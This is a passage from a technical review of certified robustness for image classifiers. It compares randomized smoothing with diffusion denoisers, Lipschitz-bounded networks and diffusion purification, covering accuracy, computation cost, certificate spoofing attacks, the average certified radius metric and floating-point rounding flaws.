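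The paper reports certified accuracies of up to 98.2% on CIFAR-10, but these aren't comparable with the other figures here. Its table labels the columns by noise level, but the results it copies from earlier papers are for certified radii. Some of its certified accuracies are also higher than the clean accuracies beside them, which is impossible if both describe the same smoothed classifier.

The paper's version for classifiers with hidden weights computes a learned pattern from the image and adds it to the image before adding the noise. If certification uses the same order, the radius does not apply to the original image, just as when a denoiser runs before the noise.

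### Certified accuracies compared

The table below gives percentages certified at the stated radii. "Extra data" refers to the CIFAR-10 classifier, and a dash marks a missing or non-comparable entry. Every method except the cascade could use a different noise level for each radius, which makes the cascade look weaker than it is. The CIFAR-10 results of Chen and colleagues, DiffSmooth, and Hedayatnia and colleagues each come from about 500 images, and the two rows of ImageNet results given in whole numbers come from 100. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

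| Method | Extra data | Extra training | Diffusion passes per noisy copy | CIFAR-10 at 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 | ImageNet at 0.5 / 1.0 / 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | yes | none | 1 | 76.7 / 63.0 / 32.1 | 71.1 / 54.3 / 29.5 |
| DensePure | yes | none | 400 | 76.6 / 64.6 / 37.4 | 77.8 / 67.0 / 42.2 |
| DiffSmooth | yes | classifier, on noisy images | 1, plus up to 21 classifier passes | 76.2 / 65.6 / 43.6 | 77.2 / 63.2 / 37.6 |
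| Cascade of three noise levels | yes | none | 1, with new copies at each level tried | 52.8 / 37.4 / 21.7 | 42.4 / 26.6 / 14.6 |
| Noised diffusion classifier | no | none | about 10,000 | 82.2 / 70.7 / 38.2 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, tested by Hedayatnia and colleagues | no | classifier, on denoised images | 1 | 69.6 / 57.0 / 42.8 | 68 / 59 / 39 |
| Training against denoiser errors | no | classifier, on the worst denoised images | 1 | 69.6 / 62.8 / 46.6 | 74 / 64 / 40 |
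| FT-CADIS | – | about 1% of the classifier | 1 | – | – / – / 39.4 |

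## What does a certificate cost in accuracy and computation?

A smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images than the classifier it is built from. It also needs several passes through the network to label an image and thousands to certify one.

### Accuracy on unperturbed images

In the ImageNet system of Carlini and colleagues, the classifier alone labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. Adding noise and running a diffusion denoiser before classification lowers this to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Compared with the classifier alone, the error rate is twice as high at σ = 0.5 and three and a half times as high at σ = 1.0.

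Accuracy falls more steeply on CIFAR-10, probably because a small image has fewer pixels from which to recover the object. The vision transformer drops from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same noise levels. Fine-tuning it on denoised images restores 3 percentage points at σ = 0.25 and 4.5 at σ = 0.5.

These figures are certified accuracies at a radius of zero, so an image counts as correct only if the procedure can show that the correct class has more than half of the votes. A system that returned the most frequent label would be right more often, especially at high noise. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' test of many-step denoising at σ = 1.5, the two accuracies differed by 18 points.

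### One noise level, one system

The defender has to choose σ before knowing what an attacker will do. A low σ suits clean images and small attacks, while a high σ suits large attacks, but the defender can't tell whether someone has altered an incoming image.

Letting a program pick σ for each image doesn't solve the problem, because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier at the chosen σ, and an attack may change that choice. Suppose the program picks σ = 0.25 for a photograph, and the classifier at that level certifies "dog" with a radius of 0.8. A perturbation of size 0.1 may make the program pick σ = 1.0 instead, and the classifier at that level may label both versions of the photograph "wolf". A valid certificate for a varying σ must also limit how fast σ can change as the image changes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a certification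 procedure for this case, which took 15 to 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 15 seconds for the standard one.

The ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues show what the usual convention of reporting the best σ for each radius hides.

| Percentage of ImageNet images | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
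| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best σ for each radius | – | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The bottom row combines results from three systems, and no single system achieves them all. The system behind the 71.1% certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, and the one that certifies 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 has a clean accuracy of 60.0%. The middle setting is a reasonable compromise. Compared with σ = 0.25, it loses 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but it certifies more than half of the images at 1.0.

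The convention is fair for comparing methods, as long as each method had the same choice of noise levels. Carlini and colleagues also print the clean accuracy beside each certified figure, so readers can see the trade-off. At a radius of 3.0, for example, the best purpose-trained classifier has a certified accuracy ten points higher than their system's, but its clean accuracy of 49.8% is ten points lower.

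### How long a certificate takes

For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues report that the diffusion model and the transformer together process 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, the 100,000 noisy copies needed for one certificate take 121 seconds. Certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks on one GPU, and doing so at three noise levels takes six weeks.

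Their ImageNet figure is ambiguous. They give the delay as "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32, so the GPU processes 32 noisy copies at once. A certificate from 10,000 copies takes 4.2 hours if each copy takes 1.5 seconds, but about eight minutes if each batch does.

Other measurements suggest that eight minutes is the right figure. Jeong and Shin needed about five minutes for 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image on eight V100s, an older type of GPU. That is at most 0.24 seconds of GPU time per copy, so 1.5 seconds on the newer A100 would be strangely slow. DiffSmooth took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies, or 0.055 seconds each, close to the 0.047 seconds that the batch reading implies. At 4.2 hours per certificate, Carlini and colleagues would also have needed about 520 GPU-days to certify their 1,000 images at three noise levels, compared with only 16 at eight minutes.

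Most of this time goes into denoising. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) timed ordinary smoothing, without a diffusion model, at 9.8 seconds for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image and, using a ResNet-50, 8.7 seconds for 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image. The pretrained systems are about 12 times slower on CIFAR-10 and about 54 times slower on ImageNet, though differences in hardware may account for part of that.

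The more elaborate methods take longer. DensePure makes 400 diffusion passes per copy, so at the speed above, 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image would take about two days. The best noised diffusion classifier needs 100 million passes for a CIFAR-10 image, which would take about a day and a half at 825 passes per second. Jeong and Shin's cascade takes on average only about 1.5 times as long as a single noise level on CIFAR-10. Their denoiser also has to be fine-tuned once, which takes about a day and a half on one A100 for CIFAR-10 and four days on eight V100s for ImageNet.

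### Predicting is much cheaper

A developer can certify a test set once, before release, to learn what share of images the system protects at each radius. After that, the system only has to return labels, which it does by majority vote over noisy copies of each image. Carlini and colleagues mention ten copies as a typical number. On ImageNet, ten copies take about half a second of GPU time if copies of other images fill the rest of the batch.

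However, ten copies are too few for the prediction procedure that has a guarantee. At a failure probability of 0.001, its statistical test abstains even if all ten votes agree, because two equally likely classes would produce a unanimous vote about twice in 1,000 tries. Eleven unanimous votes are enough. Harder images need more copies, and 100 copies take about five seconds on ImageNet.

A user who only runs prediction doesn't learn the certified radius for each image. Skipping certification doesn't make the smoothed classifier less robust, but the user knows only its certified accuracy on the test set, which may not carry over to different kinds of images. Applications that need to treat weakly protected inputs differently, for instance by passing them to a person, must certify every input.

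### Using fewer samples

Certificates from fewer copies are still valid, but they cover a smaller radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. The table below extends the earlier example of an image whose top class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5. The times assume full batches at the speeds of Carlini and colleagues' systems.

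| Noisy copies | Certified radius | Loss against 100,000 copies | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 41% | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 14% | 1.2 s | 47 s |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 3% | 12 s | 8 min |
| 100,000 | 1.145 | – | 2 min | 78 min |

Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 costs a seventh of the radius and saves 99% of the work. Below 1,000, the radius shrinks quickly.

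Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive a general rule. With n copies, the share of the ideal radius that survives is about

1 − 1.64 · z/√n,

where the ideal radius is the one from infinitely many samples and z depends on the failure probability (z ≈ 3.29 for α = 0.001). The rule gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000.

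The derivation starts from the lower bound on the top-class probability, which is about z·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) below the observed vote share. An approximate formula for Φ⁻¹ converts this gap into a proportional loss of radius, equal to z/√n times a factor that depends on p_A. Seferis and colleagues treat that factor as a constant, 1.64, when p_A is above 0.7. Their expression gives about 1.3 at a vote share of 95%, 2.5 at 70% and 2.8 at 99.9%, so the rule describes an average over many images and can be quite inaccurate for a single image.

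They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, with votes on whether its answers were harmful. On average, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half the radius from 10,000, close to the 56% and 49% that the rule predicts. Because copies can be processed in parallel, up to about 50 took roughly as long as a single answer on four A100s, around 1.6 seconds, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Seferis and colleagues note that a busy service may not gain as much, since it already fills its batches with other users' queries.

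Using fewer noisy copies can reduce certified accuracy to zero at a particular radius, even when the average loss is smaller. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% on ImageNet is for a radius of 2σ (0.5 at σ = 0.25). With 100 copies it would fall to zero, because 100 copies can never certify more than 1.5σ. With 1,000 copies, an image can be certified at that radius only if at most nine of them (0.9%) get a different label. With 10,000, the limit rises to about 1.8%. Small samples also make it harder to certify images with a narrow majority, because a class could get 55% of the votes by chance without having a true majority.

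A program can also stop sampling copies as soon as the votes settle whether an image reaches a chosen radius. Voráček proposed bounds that allow this because they remain valid however often the program checks them. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed this approach at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for the standard procedure, and at 25 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 124. It sacrifices less than the other shortcuts discussed here. With noise-trained classifiers, certified accuracies stayed within about half a point of the standard procedure's.

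### A radius for an approximation of the network

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, goes further and replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It has four steps.

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Record the features that enter its last layer and how each would change with a small change to each pixel.
2. Assume that the features change in a straight line as the pixels change. Gaussian noise on the pixels then gives class scores that also follow a Gaussian distribution, with an average equal to the clean scores. (The method adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.)
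3. Replace that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class comes first, and turn the count into a lower bound and a radius as in ordinary smoothing.

The samples in the last step take almost no computation, since none of them passes through the network. A certificate took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, a certificate took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

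Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves formal guarantees, but their proofs don't establish this for the real network. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on how often the network itself returns the winning class under noise. The bound in step 4 covers only the sampling error in draws from the Dirichlet distribution. A separate theorem limits the difference between that distribution and the Gaussian in step 2, but both are approximations, and the certificate doesn't subtract even this difference. Nothing limits the error of the straight-line assumption, which Lin and colleagues introduce for small perturbations, though at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28.

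The method can certify a radius much larger than the true one. Suppose class A leads by 2 points at the clean image, and the lead changes by only 0.1 per unit of distance nearby. Based on this slope, noise with σ = 0.5 would practically never change the predicted class, so the method would certify a radius of about 1.9. If the real network switches to another class 0.3 away in one direction, it predicts A for only 73% of noisy copies, and the true radius is 0.3.

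Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that such errors are typical. They used σ = 0.5 to test networks trained without noise. The table gives the percentages certified by counting real votes and by their method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 at 0 | CIFAR-10 at 0.5 | CIFAR-10 at 1.0 | ImageNet at 0 | ImageNet at 0.5 | ImageNet at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
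| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

Both rows are for the same kind of network and the same noise. A certificate at radius zero means that the correct class wins more than half of the noisy copies. For at least 77% of the CIFAR-10 images, the new method issued this certificate but a count of 100,000 real votes did not confirm it. The difference is better read as evidence that the approximation fails on networks that cannot handle noise, although Lin and colleagues present it as an improvement in certified accuracy.

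The radius also does not protect the label that the method returns. That label depends on a single pass through an undefended network, and Carlini and colleagues note that such networks often have accuracy near zero under attacks of size 0.5. The method's certified accuracy also fell slightly when Lin and colleagues trained the network on noise, even though such training makes a smoothed classifier more robust. They explain that noise training moves the class scores away from the conditions in which the approximation is accurate.

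### A radius predicted by another network

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. To build its training data, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of every training image, which took 180 to 190 hours. To certify a new image, the program first classifies 100 noisy copies of it to find the winning class. If the second network predicts the same winner, the program computes the radius from the predicted shares as if they were real counts.

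Bhardwaj and colleagues report 18 to 25 milliseconds per certificate on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.5 seconds when using 100,000 real copies. Those times seem to exclude the check with 100 copies, since a vote of that size took 39 milliseconds in the same test. Even with the check included, the method would be well over 100 times faster.

They acknowledge that the predictions lack a mathematical basis, and they measured the errors. The predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, by 27% to 37% on average. Most of this excess must be real error. The sampled radius is slightly smaller than the one the exact vote shares would give, but these images had average sampled radii of about 2.1σ at σ = 0.25 and 1.5σ at σ = 0.5, where 100,000 samples come within a few per cent of the exact value. About one predicted radius in five is therefore larger than the exact vote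 shares would give, whereas the procedure of Cohen and colleagues issues a false certificate at most once in 1,000 tries on average.

The second network is also undefended, so an attacker might be able to craft an image that makes it predict a large radius. Its predictions could still help decide which images are worth certifying properly. Predictions from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing could also help with this if the network tolerates noise.

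### Networks built to certify in one pass

Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid sampling, but making them accurate on large datasets has been difficult. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, shift some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image, and take absolute values, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs. Keeping the matrices exactly orthogonal during training used to be slow. Hu and colleagues speed this up by approximating each small update and correcting the accumulated error once per epoch.

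LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%. The table compares LipNeXt with two smoothed classifiers at the same radius.

| System | Certified at 1.0 | Clean accuracy | Data used to train the classifier | Cost of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 22.4% | 41.0% | ImageNet | one pass |
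| Noise-trained ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | 37% | 57% | ImageNet | 100,000 passes |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 54.3% | 77.1% | ImageNet and a larger collection | 10,000 passes through two networks |

The radii are comparable. Carlini and colleagues convert theirs to colour values between 0 and 1, and Hu and colleagues use radii such as 36/255, which imply the same scale. The pretrained classifier was trained on many more photographs, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the ResNet-50 of 2019 was trained on ImageNet alone, is far smaller than LipNeXt and still certified 15 points more.

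Diffusion denoised smoothing also certifies more images than LipNeXt at a smaller radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which certifies 41.2% of images with 57.0% clean accuracy. Diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 71.1% at 0.5, and therefore at least as many at 0.14. The two LipNeXt models show that Lipschitz networks face the same trade-off as smoothed ones. The designer has to pick a target radius in advance, and a larger radius lowers clean accuracy.

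On CIFAR-10, the gap is much narrower. When its training data includes additional images generated by a diffusion model, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with 88.1% for diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 0.25. It certifies 68.6% of images at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42, while the smoothed system certifies 76.7% at 0.25 and 63.0% at 0.5. Without the generated images, LipNeXt has 85.0% clean accuracy and certifies 43.3% at 0.42. The fairest comparison is with the smoothed Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, which has 83.8% clean accuracy and certifies 55.7% at the larger radius of 0.5.

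Training a network specially for smoothing also reduces computation, though certification still takes more than one pass. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a network that certifies an ImageNet image in 53 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for classical smoothing. The network also certified more images than diffusion denoised smoothing and DensePure when those used a classifier with the same number of parameters. However, it requires the special training that the pretrained approach was meant to avoid.

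Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because a small share of its certificates may be false and reducing that share takes many more samples. But the failure probability can be lowered without more samples if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. For the image with 99% of the votes, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies reduces the radius by less than 1%. Still, no number of samples brings the failure probability to zero, and LipNeXt needs only one pass to compute both a prediction and its radius.

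## What does a certified radius guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A certified radius R for an image x is a claim that a particular smoothed classifier returns the same label for every image less than an ℓ2 distance R from x. The certification procedure makes a false claim of this kind with probability at most α.

A certified radius R applies to one image, so a second photograph of the same dog needs its own certificate. It also applies to only one combination of noise level, denoiser, classifier and vote. The radius limits the size of a change in the ℓ2 norm, and converting the guarantee to another norm usually makes it much weaker. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack exists beyond R. The failure probability α covers only sampling error, not faults in the software that computes the certificate.

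The guarantee holds however an attacker searches for a perturbation, even with unlimited computing power and a method nobody has invented yet.

### Similar parts without a certificate

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that uses nearly the same parts as diffusion denoised smoothing. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model over many steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It doesn't take a vote or compute a radius. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distribution of attacked images further from that of clean ones, but this result doesn't limit what an attacker can do to any single image.

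They therefore measured robustness by attacking the system. Under attacks with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, it correctly labelled 70.64% of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about five points more than the best comparable network in their table that was trained without extra data.

A gradient attack on DiffPure has to work backwards through every denoising step, which takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation, without storing the intermediate steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that the adjoint method made the attack too weak. They built a stand-in for the defence with fewer denoising steps and computed its gradient directly. Their attack took 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. It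 reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same type of attack used the adjoint method. The accuracy of a similar defence, GDMP, fell from a reported 75.59% to 24.06%.

Nobody knows how much further such figures could fall, partly because strong attacks are slow. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a simpler, nine-step diffusion purifier processed only 16 images a day on each A100. Accuracy was 14.1%, counting an image as broken if any of 100 attack iterations produced a wrong label. Some of those wrong labels may have occurred by chance, because the purifier's output varies from run to run.

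This randomness seems to account for much of DiffPure's measured robustness. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random choices in advance and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly evade attacks and do little to remove the perturbation. Randomized smoothing also depends on randomness, but its theorem concerns the vote share over all possible noise, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging over the noise.

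DiffPure's accuracy fell only in the ℓ∞ test. Under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, it was 79.45% against Lee and Kim's stronger attack, about the same as the original 78.58%. Diffusion denoised smoothing with the same type of Wide-ResNet certifies 55.7% at that radius. This is a lower limit on the smoothed model's robustness, whereas the 79.45% is an upper limit on DiffPure's. Carlini and colleagues call the two kinds of result "orthogonal". The ℓ2 certificates also offer little help in the ℓ∞ setting, because a perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm well above 0.5.

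### Certificates for wrong labels

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Papers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, but Cullen and colleagues object that this description assumes the original image is clean and correctly labelled. If someone has already altered the image so that the classifier gets it wrong, the nearest image with a different label may be a correctly labelled one, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will keep giving the wrong label within the radius.

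A classifier could ignore its input and return the same class with probability 0.75 for every image. At σ = 0.5, if the vote shares are known exactly, each image gets a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. On a test set with ten equally common classes, nine out of ten of these certificates are for wrong labels.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an image has been attacked, and that the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between classes, but no theorem guarantees this.

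Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built images that defeat this rule of thumb. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. It looks for a change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label to many noisy copies of the image, and it penalises three things that would make the change conspicuous:

- a large average change in any colour channel
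- abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels
- different changes to red, green and blue

The remaining perturbation is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a shadow. In one ImageNet example, a black swan is classified as a "hook" with a large certified radius. The attack found a wrong label for every validation image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table gives the average certified radii.

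| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a full search might have found larger radii. Even so, a user who trusted any image with a radius above 0.3 would have accepted many of the altered images.

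Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 by bound propagation instead of smoothing. For the larger networks, about 33% of attack images received a certificate for a wrong label, while about 29% of natural images received one for the right label.

### Does this damage the guarantee for a clean image?

Ghiasi and colleagues say that their spoofing attack does not invalidate any certificate, because each altered image lies outside the certified radius of the original. Suppose the original is certified as "swan" within radius R and the altered image is certified as "hook" within radius R′. No image can be within both radii, because the smoothed classifier gives each image only one label. The two images must therefore be at least R + R′ apart, so a larger spoofed certificate requires a larger change.

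A pair of images with the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5 must be at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about five of its 256 levels, which is hard to see. Spoofing works because certified radii are small compared with the changes that people overlook.

A certificate's value thus depends on what the user knows about the image. Researchers who measure certified accuracy know the right labels and that their test images are unaltered, so their certificates do rule out errors. Cullen and colleagues accept this but point out that a deployed system usually lacks this knowledge.

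A certificate is useful even for an image that may already have been altered. If the certified radius is R′ and the alteration was smaller than R′, the original image lies within that radius and gets the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the alteration did not cause the error.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates help attackers by showing them where searching is pointless. They recommend giving only trusted users access to the radii. This makes sense if attackers can only query the system, but an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii anyway.

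A certificate still offers partial protection, since it rules out a whole family of attacks and forces an attacker to make larger changes. Cullen and colleagues grant this but argue that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards, so that certification becomes "security theatre". They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people behave. The risk of neglect is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but it doesn't make the certified system any easier to attack.

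### Distance is a poor measure of meaning

Certification treats every image within the radius as having the same true label, and it doesn't cover images beyond the radius. However, a person can judge that some images within the radius have a different label and that some images beyond it have the same one.

Some changes that people hardly notice are very large in ℓ2 terms. Raising every colour value by 10 on the 0–255 scale has an ℓ2 size of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, which is larger than most certified radii reported for these datasets. Small rotations and shifts can also exceed the radius, because they move every edge in the picture. A smoothed classifier may well classify the changed images correctly, but its certificates don't guarantee this.

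Diffusion models offer no special protection here. Nie and colleagues list colour changes as a weakness of DiffPure. *TARO* (2026) tested smooth perturbations designed to look natural, with no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, and both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A diffusion model learns to remove fine-grained random noise, but a smooth perturbation looks more like part of the picture.

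The opposite failure occurs when a change within the radius alters what the image shows, because the certified classifier must keep its old label, which is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. In their ImageNet example, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps the goldfinch label under every change of that size would correctly ignore the noise, but it would also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

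They demonstrated the problem on MNIST's handwritten digits because it was the only image task on which models withstood large perturbations. For a given test digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then changed the test digit's pixels to look more like that image, within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, people's labels changed for 88% of the digits edited by hand and 37% of those edited by the program.

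They then tested a network certified by bound propagation to be correct on 87% of test digits at the same limit of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% figure was sound, but it assumed that altering a digit within the limit would not change the correct answer.

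No choice of radius fully solves this. If the radius is smaller than the smallest change that alters the true label, larger changes that preserve the label may still fool the classifier. If the radius is larger, the classifier must be wrong somewhere inside it. Replacing ℓ2 with a distance that matches human judgement is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had one could label each new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled image.

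For the systems described so far, excessive invariance is mostly a future problem. An ℓ2 change of 3.0, the largest radius in the ImageNet comparisons, can alter a patch of about seven by seven pixels by a quarter of the brightness range. That could erase a very small object, but it is far too small a change to add a pineapple. Larger radii would make the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues also found that even MNIST networks trained to resist only ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did. The changes to those digits were much larger than the ones the networks were trained to resist, so keeping the radius modest may not fully prevent the effect.

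### When one number summarises many radii

Many papers on smoothing summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average can be arbitrarily large for a useless classifier.

Their proof uses a classifier that always returns the most common class in the test set. With K classes, that class makes up at least 1/K of the images. On those images, the classifier is correct and all N votes agree, so each gets the largest radius that N samples can certify. The average over the whole test set is therefore at least

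(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

This grows without limit as N does. To push the average above a target M, it is enough to choose

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the argument holds.)

The theorem matters more in principle than in practice. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of 0.38, while an ordinary noise-trained network on CIFAR-10 has 0.53. The constant classifier would need about 10²⁴ samples per image to reach an average of 1.0.

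With two classes, the effect appears at realistic sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier, which is right on half of the images, with one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. At σ = 1, the constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It stays ahead with more samples, although any user would prefer the other classifier.

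The average certified radius increases far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. With 100,000 samples, raising the correct class's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius. If the correct class starts with no votes, its share must rise to 76% to add as much, and the first 50 points add nothing.

Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias matters by training a network to exploit it. They dropped the hardest images partway through training, sampled the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still caused errors on them. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their method discarded a fifth of the training images and gave a higher average radius than any of the six published methods they compared it with. The table compares the result with ordinary noise training. All values are percentages except the average radius.

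| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Concentrating on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods made similar progress. But the average radius does not reflect the loss of nine points of clean accuracy. In papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, Sun and colleagues also found ten that customised a model and claimed the best results. Seven of these based the claim on the average radius alone, without achieving higher certified accuracy at every radius.

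Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of samples and the same α, papers can report the best certified accuracy at each radius, as Carlini and colleagues did. However, a single system may not achieve all of these figures.

If sample sizes vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, estimated from a large sample for each test image. Readers can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for any sample size and α without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. For their own CIFAR-10 network, 31.6% of images reach that value, so its certified accuracy would be about 31.6%. One classifier is better than another at every setting only if it has more images above every p_A threshold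 from 0.5 to 1, and in many pairs of methods neither meets that condition.

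## Can the software break the mathematical guarantee?

The smoothing theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, exact Gaussian noise and independent samples. A computer only approximates these, and the program may also contain bugs. The resulting errors range from a wrong sixteenth digit to a certified radius several times too large.

### Rounding in the computed radius

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision, a common format for neural networks). They round the result of every operation. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0.

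In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples that exploit this rounding. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. If rounding makes the computed distance slightly too large, some images within the certified radius lie across the boundary. The attack moves an image straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tries many perturbations that differ only in their last digits.

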